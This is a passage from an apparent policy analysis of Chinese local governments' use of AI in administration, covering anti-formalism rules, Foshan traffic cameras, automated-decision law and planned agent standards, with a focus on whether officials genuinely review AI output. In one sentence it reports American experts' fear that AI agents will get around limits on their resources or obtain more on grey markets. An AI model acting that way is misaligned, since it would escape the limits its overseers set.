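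The proposed remedies are for officials to do their research first and check AI-generated text item by item, and for offices to decide which documents require a site visit. Xie also wanted superiors to demand fewer documents and stop judging achievements by paperwork, recognising that officials use AI to satisfy demands from above and not only because they are lazy.

Other state media have given human control a prominent place. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) is an interview with the engineer Wu Hequan, published in March, four months before Xi's speech, with a note that Wu's views were not necessarily the newspaper's. During the enthusiasm of February 2025, Xinhua quoted the computer scientist Zhan Jianfeng, who warned that AI can invent content and cannot bear responsibility, so human review is necessary. In China Daily, Ma quoted a warning from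 Wang Lei, the chairman of an AI company, that deploying DeepSeek does not by itself make a government more efficient and can cost millions of yuan. Wang's company sells software meant to turn such deployments into efficiency gains, so his warning was partly a sales pitch.

These examples suggest that the press does more than promote AI. But Xie did not name any office or report, while the stories about Futian name the district and give its figures. An official can take Futian's example to a superior and ask for the same software. Xie's criticism in Sichuan Daily is much easier to ignore, since every reader can assume that Xie means someone else. Criticism of AI-written reports also has limited relevance to models that sort complaints or recommend penalties, where mistakes affect residents directly.

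### What foreign readers see

Foreign coverage is also selective. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) introduced its translation of the October 2025 guidelines with a summary that mentions faster paperwork, more effective surveillance and the prediction of events such as natural disasters. The summary includes a warning against careless adoption but leaves out the requirement that models should only support officials. Xinhua's English summary of the agent guidelines similarly leaves out that users have the final say.

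Some of what Chinese governments want from AI can fairly be called surveillance, but the guidelines also promote routine maintenance work, such as inspecting roads and bridges. CSET was more careful in describing a list of over 100 possible uses from Xiamen, a city in Fujian. Its note described most of them as innocuous, such as finding mistakes in paperwork or helping teachers mark assignments, but drew attention to several others, mainly from district governments.

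Organisations that worry about runaway AI, such as MIRI, choose different material again. Geopolitechs points out that many American experts fear agents will get around limits on their resources or obtain more on grey markets. Someone who follows only this debate may see Xi's speech as the main news about human control in China and miss the clerks who have to approve AI drafts.

Foreign coverage probably has little direct influence on street offices, but it does affect what outsiders believe about them, because outsiders find cameras and rogue agents much more interesting than misrouted complaints.

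### Does coverage change what officials do?

Nobody seems to have published a study showing that news coverage changes how Chinese officials deploy or check AI. Publicity may well encourage cities to copy one another, but they also receive orders from higher levels of government, get visits from suppliers and hear directly what neighbouring cities are doing.

News about Futian's AI employees is unlikely to explain the early DeepSeek launches, although DeepSeek's own sudden fame might. Futian publicised the AI employees on 15 February 2025, and the earliest report in the sample appeared on 17 February. Longgang already had DeepSeek running on 8 February, Ganzhou announced its deployment on 14 February, and Wuxi and Guangzhou followed on 16 February. The news about Futian could have influenced some of the governments that adopted the model later.

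The guardian rule offers a better way to measure the effect of publicity, because few cities would invent it independently. None of the 15 reports mentions another city with such a rule. Researchers could look for the rule in later regulations from other cities, then compare places where the local Party newspaper had reported the guardian with places where it had covered only the software. If the rule appeared more often in the first group, publicity might have helped to spread human control. This would not prove that publicity was the cause, because Party newspapers tend to cover what local leaders already support, and the same leaders would have decided whether to adopt the rule.

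## What restrains local deployment

Central authorities criticise wasteful digital projects, discourage counties from building their own AI models, and warn about leaks. Residents can contest some automated decisions, or complain publicly when contesting them is too much trouble. These pressures can slow or stop a project, but very few of them require officials to check an AI system's output more carefully.

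### The campaign against digital formalism

Digital formalism is the official term for digital projects that produce appearances or extra paperwork instead of results. An example would be an app that grid workers must open every morning even though nobody uses what it records. In August 2024 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued rules against formalism of all kinds. According to People's Daily, these were the first rules on reducing burdens at the grassroots to have the status of Party regulations.

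In their October 2025 guidelines on large models, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning commission apply the rules to AI. They tell departments not to blindly chase technological leadership or new concepts. Departments should also avoid duplicate or useless systems, projects that nobody reviews beforehand or maintains afterwards, forced or ineffective use, and repeated requests for the same data. The Guangxi county secretary's order that officials download DeepSeek came before the guidelines, but it would probably have broken their clause on forced use.

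Most of this concerns waste. The clause on forced use comes closest to protecting human judgment, because it lets a clerk decide a case without seeing a model's recommendation. But the agencies do not define forced use. If superiors expect a clerk to finish 40 cases a day instead of 20, the clerk may have to rely on the software even if nobody has ordered them to.

Officials are enforcing the campaign to some extent. Central authorities publicised 27 cases of formalism in the two years after the rules appeared, ten of them in 2026. One recent case involved a state-owned company that pursued "digital innovation" regardless of its circumstances. That is very few cases for such a large country, but lower levels of government also make their own checks. Xinhua reports that officials in Shenyang made unannounced visits to more than 90 offices and project sites in the first half of 2026 and found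 29 problems. A department head who fears blame may worry more about such a visit than about a notice concerning a distant company. The news reports on these cases and visits do not mention anyone being criticised for approving AI output without reading it.

The campaign could even discourage review of AI drafts. Qinghai province now checks its draft documents against 35 questions, up from 13, including whether they require offices to be ranked too often or to submit the same data repeatedly. An instruction to record every correction to an AI draft might fail this check because it adds paperwork.

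In other cases, the campaign treats people as the source of error. A large company in Tongxiang, Zhejiang, used to need more than ten statisticians to process over 2,000 invoices by hand for one monthly report. The province now takes such figures directly from companies' financial systems, partly so that nobody can alter them on the way. Removing people makes sense if the main risk is falsified data.

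A related reform, which bars higher departments from giving townships and streets tasks outside their official lists of duties, may do more for human judgment. In Lirang, a town in Chongqing, local staff used to monitor waste water from about 440 hectares of fish ponds without the technical skills to do so. The district's agriculture and environment agencies now share that work. The same rule could stop a city from sending thousands of AI alerts to a street office and counting that as human review, unless checking them is already on the office's list.

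### Shared models for counties

The October guidelines also restrict who may build a model. Provinces may manage large models and computing power centrally and offer them to the governments below. Prefecture-level cities must follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower governments should "in principle" use models from the government above them rather than build their own. The agencies want to prevent duplication, "model silos" and the security risks of many small systems.

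This rule limits the number of models, but a county can still apply a shared model to complaints, benefits and inspections, and may do so sooner because it does not have to buy servers. The agencies also suggest paying suppliers according to use. That would give a poor county some reason to use the model sparingly, but the supplier would want the county to use it more.

Sharing a model could improve checking. A province can afford specialists whom a county cannot, and it can combine corrections from 100 counties to find an error that each has seen only once. But if the shared model relies on an outdated benefit rule, all 100 counties may make the same mistake. A clerk who notices it can correct that case but has to ask the province to fix the model. The guidelines require departments to collect users' feedback and respond promptly, but they set no deadline.

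### Xi's warning against rushing in

On 20 January 2026, Xi Jinping told provincial and ministerial leaders not to rush in all at once or follow trends recklessly. *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) interprets this as a warning to provinces not to treat AI as an unchecked spending race, and links it to China's idle data centres.

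The full text of the speech, which the Party journal Qiushi published at the end of April, supports only part of this interpretation. The warning is about "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth based on advanced technology. Xi wanted provinces to adapt innovation to local conditions and keep the strengths of their traditional industries. He mentioned AI in a different passage, as a source of both development and hidden dangers. The warning could reasonably cover a province that overspends on AI, but Xi was not discussing AI in government offices or who should check it.

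In another passage, more relevant to local AI targets, Xi criticised local governments and departments for making plans that ignore reality and copy others, and for raising targets at each level. Chongqing had done something similar with the national adoption target a month earlier. The speech may have influenced the city's less hurried plan of July 2026, but the city gave no reason for the change.

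Xi also attacked vanity projects, new leaders who neglect obligations inherited from their predecessors, and a vicious circle in which "numbers produce officials and officials produce numbers". Four days earlier, a meeting led by Cai Qi, a member of the Party's top leadership, had called for better ways to prevent vanity projects and for action on hidden burdens at the grassroots, according to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official urges continued efforts to address pointless formalities* (2026).

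Officials who take this criticism of vanity projects seriously might launch fewer systems and maintain existing ones better. But the criticism is aimed at projects that do little good, such as a chatbot that nobody uses. A popular dispatch system could pass as a success even if operators accept its suggestions without reading them.

### Security warnings about agents

In March 2026, while Yixing and Shaoxing were introducing agents based on OpenClaw, the industry ministry and some regional authorities warned about such systems. Zhang lists the risks as data leaks, unauthorised access and weaknesses in the supply chain (the outside software and services an agent depends on). On 1 July, the standards committee TC260 issued a practice guideline on using agents securely, from first assessment to retirement. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guideline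 as a way to help individuals and organisations comply with existing laws, so it mainly adds advice rather than new obligations.

Some security measures also help keep people in control. An agent without access to the payment system cannot pay a wrong claim, even if its supervisor is inattentive. But limits on access do not help a clerk judge whether the agent has done a permitted task well. Yixing's agent could misread residents' feedback without any leak or intrusion, so no security alert would warn the officials who use its analysis.

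Beijing can delay AI deployment when it wants to. The Standard reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the cyberspace regulator finished its rules on generative AI. Local governments did not wait in the same way before deploying DeepSeek in 2025.

### What happened when Hainan counted forms

In December 2024 the General Office of the State Council issued guidance that grassroots staff should report each piece of data only once. Hainan, an island province in the south, tried this first in Haikou's Qiongshan district. A grid worker there had told a reporter that filling in forms sometimes felt like the full-time job, with the real work done in spare moments.

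People's Daily reporter Cao Wenxuan writes in a commentary that the pilot cut the number of forms from 58 towns, streets and departments by 95%, from 3,163 to 152. The province extended the system across its whole territory in July 2025. The average township or street now fills in 26 forms a month, down from 96. Xinhua reports that the system can also fill in about 30% of the fields that different forms share.

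The reform seems to have helped. Community workers told Cao that they used to spend half a day combining forms by hand and can now visit more households. In Tunchang county, the system compares civil affairs, health and police records to find elderly people who are not receiving an allowance they qualify for, and payments that continue after the recipient has died.

The number of forms is only a rough measure of the burden, because one long form can take as much time as ten short ones. Neither Cao nor Xinhua reports the total hours that staff saved. Cao adds that in some places with similar systems, departments still send extra forms privately through WeChat, which keeps them out of the official count. Cao does not name these places, so this does not show that Hainan's figures are wrong.

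Hainan's experience suggests that local officials will cut something back when their superiors count it. A numerical target for human review might work as quickly and be just as easy to get around. If a city required officials to open every AI recommendation, they could open each one for two seconds and report a 100% review rate.

A check before launch might be harder to avoid. In Dongliao county, Jilin province, a new form needs approval before it can enter the shared system. A city could similarly refuse to launch an AI system until the department shows who will review its output and how much time they will have. As with the WeChat forms, staff could still get around this check by using an unapproved chatbot on their own phones.

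### What the two laws require

Residents' ability to restrain local deployment depends largely on whether they can challenge a decision. The most relevant privacy rule is Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, translated in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. It requires anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions to keep the process transparent and the results fair. When such a decision significantly affects a person's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

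The law applies to local governments as well as companies. In Prighter's translation, Article 37 extends the rules for state bodies to organisations that laws or regulations authorise to manage public affairs, so a city cannot avoid Article 24 by giving the work to such an organisation.

The right to refuse a decision applies only if the decision was made "solely" by automated means, which leaves a large gap. If software rejects a resident's benefit claim and an official confirms the rejection after two seconds, the city can argue that a person made the decision and that the resident has no right to refuse it. Futian's guardian rule could weaken a resident's position in this way if the guardian's confirmation is only a formality. The resident may still be able to demand an explanation, because that right does not require the decision to be wholly automated. But a misrouted complaint may not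 affect anyone's rights significantly enough for either right to apply.

The second law is more specific about checking. Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) covers cameras and other electronic devices that agencies use to collect evidence of violations. Its requirements bind local enforcement agencies directly:

- Before using a device, the agency must put it through legal and technical review. The device must meet the relevant standards, stand in a reasonable place with clear signs, and have a publicly announced location.
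- The agency must check that each record is true, clear, complete and accurate. It may not use a record as evidence for a penalty if it has not checked the record or if the record fails the check.
- The agency must tell the person promptly and make it easy to see the evidence and respond to it. It may not restrict the right to respond, even indirectly.

This duty is firmer than anything in the central guidelines on AI, because an agency that ignores it cannot use the evidence. But Article 41 requires the agency to do the checking and does not specify that a human must do it. It also concerns devices that record violations, so it does not clearly cover a model that later recommends a fine or drafts the decision.

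Traffic police must check camera records within five days of uploading them to the command platform, according to a Ministry of Public Security rule cited in a resident's application, which a 2024 review decision by the Guangzhou city government quotes. Only approved records become evidence. The police had declined to give the resident the number of violations at different camera locations, and the resident argued that they only had to search for the figures and export them. Such figures could help the public find badly placed cameras.

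### The Foshan road junction

A motorway junction in Foshan, Guangdong, shows why checking each record may not be enough. In April 2021 drivers complained online that cameras at a Y-shaped fork had caught 624,149 people and brought in more than 120 million yuan in fines. The traffic police denied this, and their statement in 环球网's *佛山交警回应“高速路口62万人被罚”* (2021) put the number of violations at 184,373 between 18 March 2020 and 1 April 2021.

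The police figure still amounts to about 485 violations a day, or roughly one for every hundred vehicles on that side of the road. Most were illegal lane changes, for which the usual penalty was 200 yuan and three licence points, according to *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway* (Zheng, 2021). If every driver had paid 200 yuan, the total would have been about 37 million yuan. The online count would give about 125 million yuan, so the rumoured total probably came from multiplying that disputed count by the usual fine.

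The disputed count may also have covered a longer period than the police count, which included only violations recorded after the new equipment began work. 鲁, 刘 and 毛 (2021), three Xinhua reporters who investigated the junction, found that drivers had been caught at the same spot before March 2020, when it had a different name, and that the ring road had cameras by 2017 at the latest.

At the fork, the reporters saw several vehicles cross the solid line within a minute. The road markings before the fork didn't direct drivers to change lanes early. Lorries had to stay in the two right-hand lanes, so a lorry driver heading for Jiangmen needed to change lanes several hundred metres before the fork or cross the line illegally.

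An officer could have checked 485 records a day in about four hours, at 30 seconds each. The officer would probably have approved most of them, because the vehicles had crossed the line. The problem was the road layout. Someone needed to ask why so many drivers were making the same mistake, and an officer looking at one photograph after another was unlikely to do so.

The police defended the cameras, saying that the signs and markings had been accepted as meeting the national standard and that accidents had fallen from 85 in the previous year to 39, and injuries from 13 to three. Changes in traffic during the pandemic may have contributed. The police still arranged for a broken line that allowed drivers to change lanes, earlier signs, and an end to the restriction on lorries one kilometre before the fork. They also promised to examine cameras and markings across the city, but their statement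 did not mention refunds.

Article 41 did not apply to these fines. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the revised law on 22 January 2021, but it took effect only on 15 July, as NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People’s Republic of China* records. The committee adopted it before the Foshan scandal, so the scandal cannot have prompted the revision. Under the new law, a driver could have argued that the camera's location was unreasonable, and the police could have replied that the junction met the national standard. The result would have depended on how much weight the reviewer gave to drivers' actual experience.

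The way cameras were funded had encouraged some cities to install too many. Han Deyun, a lawyer and national legislator, told the Xinhua reporters that suppliers used to pay for the equipment and recover the cost from fines, so a city that needed 100 cameras might install 1,000. In Chengdu, the supplier's share of the fines was as high as 39%. The authorities later banned such arrangements, and fines now go to the treasury, but an industry source said many of the old cameras were still running. The reporters did not establish that Foshan's camera had been installed for profit.

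### Why few people appeal

Han also observed that most drivers pay even when they think the signs are unreasonable, which is understandable when the fine is 200 yuan and an appeal may take days. But the agency can take a low number of appeals as evidence that its cameras work well.

Drivers who do appeal sometimes win. In March 2021 the justice bureau of Shanghai's Putuo district examined complaints from 21 people fined on a stretch of road under long-term construction. It found that lane signs were missing and old and new markings overlapped. The traffic police cancelled the fines after the bureau recommended that they reconsider. This was administrative review, in which another part of government examines an agency's decision. It meant that someone outside the traffic police looked at the road as well as the photographs.

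Reaching that person can be difficult. In a 2024 application to the Guangzhou city government, a driver surnamed Chen described receiving a text message about a traffic violation. Chen objected through the police app that the photograph showed neither the place nor the car clearly. The app returned the objection the same day, and Chen could not reach a human operator on the hotline. Chen then accepted and paid the fine to get a formal decision to challenge. This is only the driver's account, and the fine may have been correct. But if the account is accurate, the app made it hard to exercise the right to respond that Article 41 protects.

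Court rulings could settle how much human involvement the two laws require. No published ruling yet seems to apply Article 24 to a Chinese government's automated decision, or to decide whether a quick click by an official is enough to make the decision human. Until a court rules, a cautious legal department might insist on proper review, while a department in a hurry could reasonably think a click is enough.

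In Foshan, public anger achieved more in a few days than individual complaints seem to have done in a year. Drivers could compare their fines because they were all fined at the same place, and one person filmed 27 vehicles breaking the rules there in three minutes. Residents whose benefit claims were wrongly rejected by a model would have more trouble finding each other. The Henan depositors whose health codes turned red could see the harm immediately, but many people harmed by an AI recommendation cannot.

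### Ratings that do not look like decisions

Some automated judgments are even harder to challenge because they are not formal decisions. A 2026 study by Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, examined social ratings that turn records of people's behaviour into scores. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, Lin argued that such ratings may not appear to affect legal rights or duties directly, but can influence how people are treated in health care, lending and access to government programmes. Lin also warned that poor data or badly designed models could produce unfair scores.

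This matters for appeals because the Administrative Penalty Law defines a penalty as a punishment that reduces a person's rights and interests or adds to their duties. A fine clearly meets that definition, but a low score may not, since it formally takes nothing away. The city can then argue that the law's protections for people facing penalties do not apply, and a court may decline to hear a case about a score that has no legal effect of its own.

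The person may have to wait for a consequence, such as a refused loan or more frequent inspections, and then prove that the score caused it. The bank can say it made its own decision, and the city can say it only supplied information. Article 24 might still help because it covers decisions that significantly affect a person's interests, but the person would need to know that the score existed and persuade the city that the score counted as a decision.

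Lin found that ratings could also help governments identify needs and risks. One of Lin's examples is a platform in Anhui province that combines data to find people on low incomes and improve their access to welfare. But someone the platform overlooks may never be formally refused welfare, and so may have no decision to appeal.

Ratings of ordinary residents are less common than foreign accounts often suggest. Lin cites research showing that only a limited number of Chinese cities run such programmes, and different agencies use separate systems. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* describes a city of one million people with 389 scoring rules, 265 of which punish bad behaviour. About a third of the offences were not already covered by laws or regulations. The city also monitored government employees more intensively than other residents, so the officials who run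 the system may have their own reasons to be careful about criticising it.

The same difficulty affects the software that flags hotline callers as possible threats. When the police question a caller because of a flag, the caller may not know that the software flagged them, and so can't appeal against it.

### The agent standard and planned legislation

China is drafting stronger rules, but it is too early to know how much they will cover human review. On 27 June 2026, the national standards administration ordered work to begin on a mandatory standard called *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*, one of 29 planned standards (国家标准委, 2026).

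The schedule allows 18 months, until late December 2027. The drafters are the state-owned telecom company China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national centre for responding to network emergencies. They have plenty of technical expertise, but none is a street office or hotline centre. The administration has told those responsible to consult widely, which could give local staff a chance to explain how many approvals they can realistically handle.

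The published plan so far gives a title, a schedule and the organisations involved, but not the requirements. An inspector could easily test whether an agent waits for approval before deleting a case file, but not whether the approving official has read the file.

The drafters could require agents to record what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what changed before approval. Auditors could then find an official who approved 300 cases in ten minutes and look more closely at those cases. A standard focused mainly on hacking and leaks might omit this requirement.

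New legislation could go further by creating duties for government departments and rights for residents. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on laws for the healthy development of AI, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The subjects include data, computing power, algorithms, cybersecurity and key uses of AI. The use of AI in government decisions could count as a key use, but the plan includes no commitment to regulate it.

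Review would be much easier to check if a law required departments to record who changed or rejected an AI output and to show those records to courts and outside auditors. The law could also close the gap in Article 24 by treating a decision as automated when the official had no realistic chance to examine it. The resident whose benefit claim got two seconds of attention could then challenge the quality of the review as well as the result.
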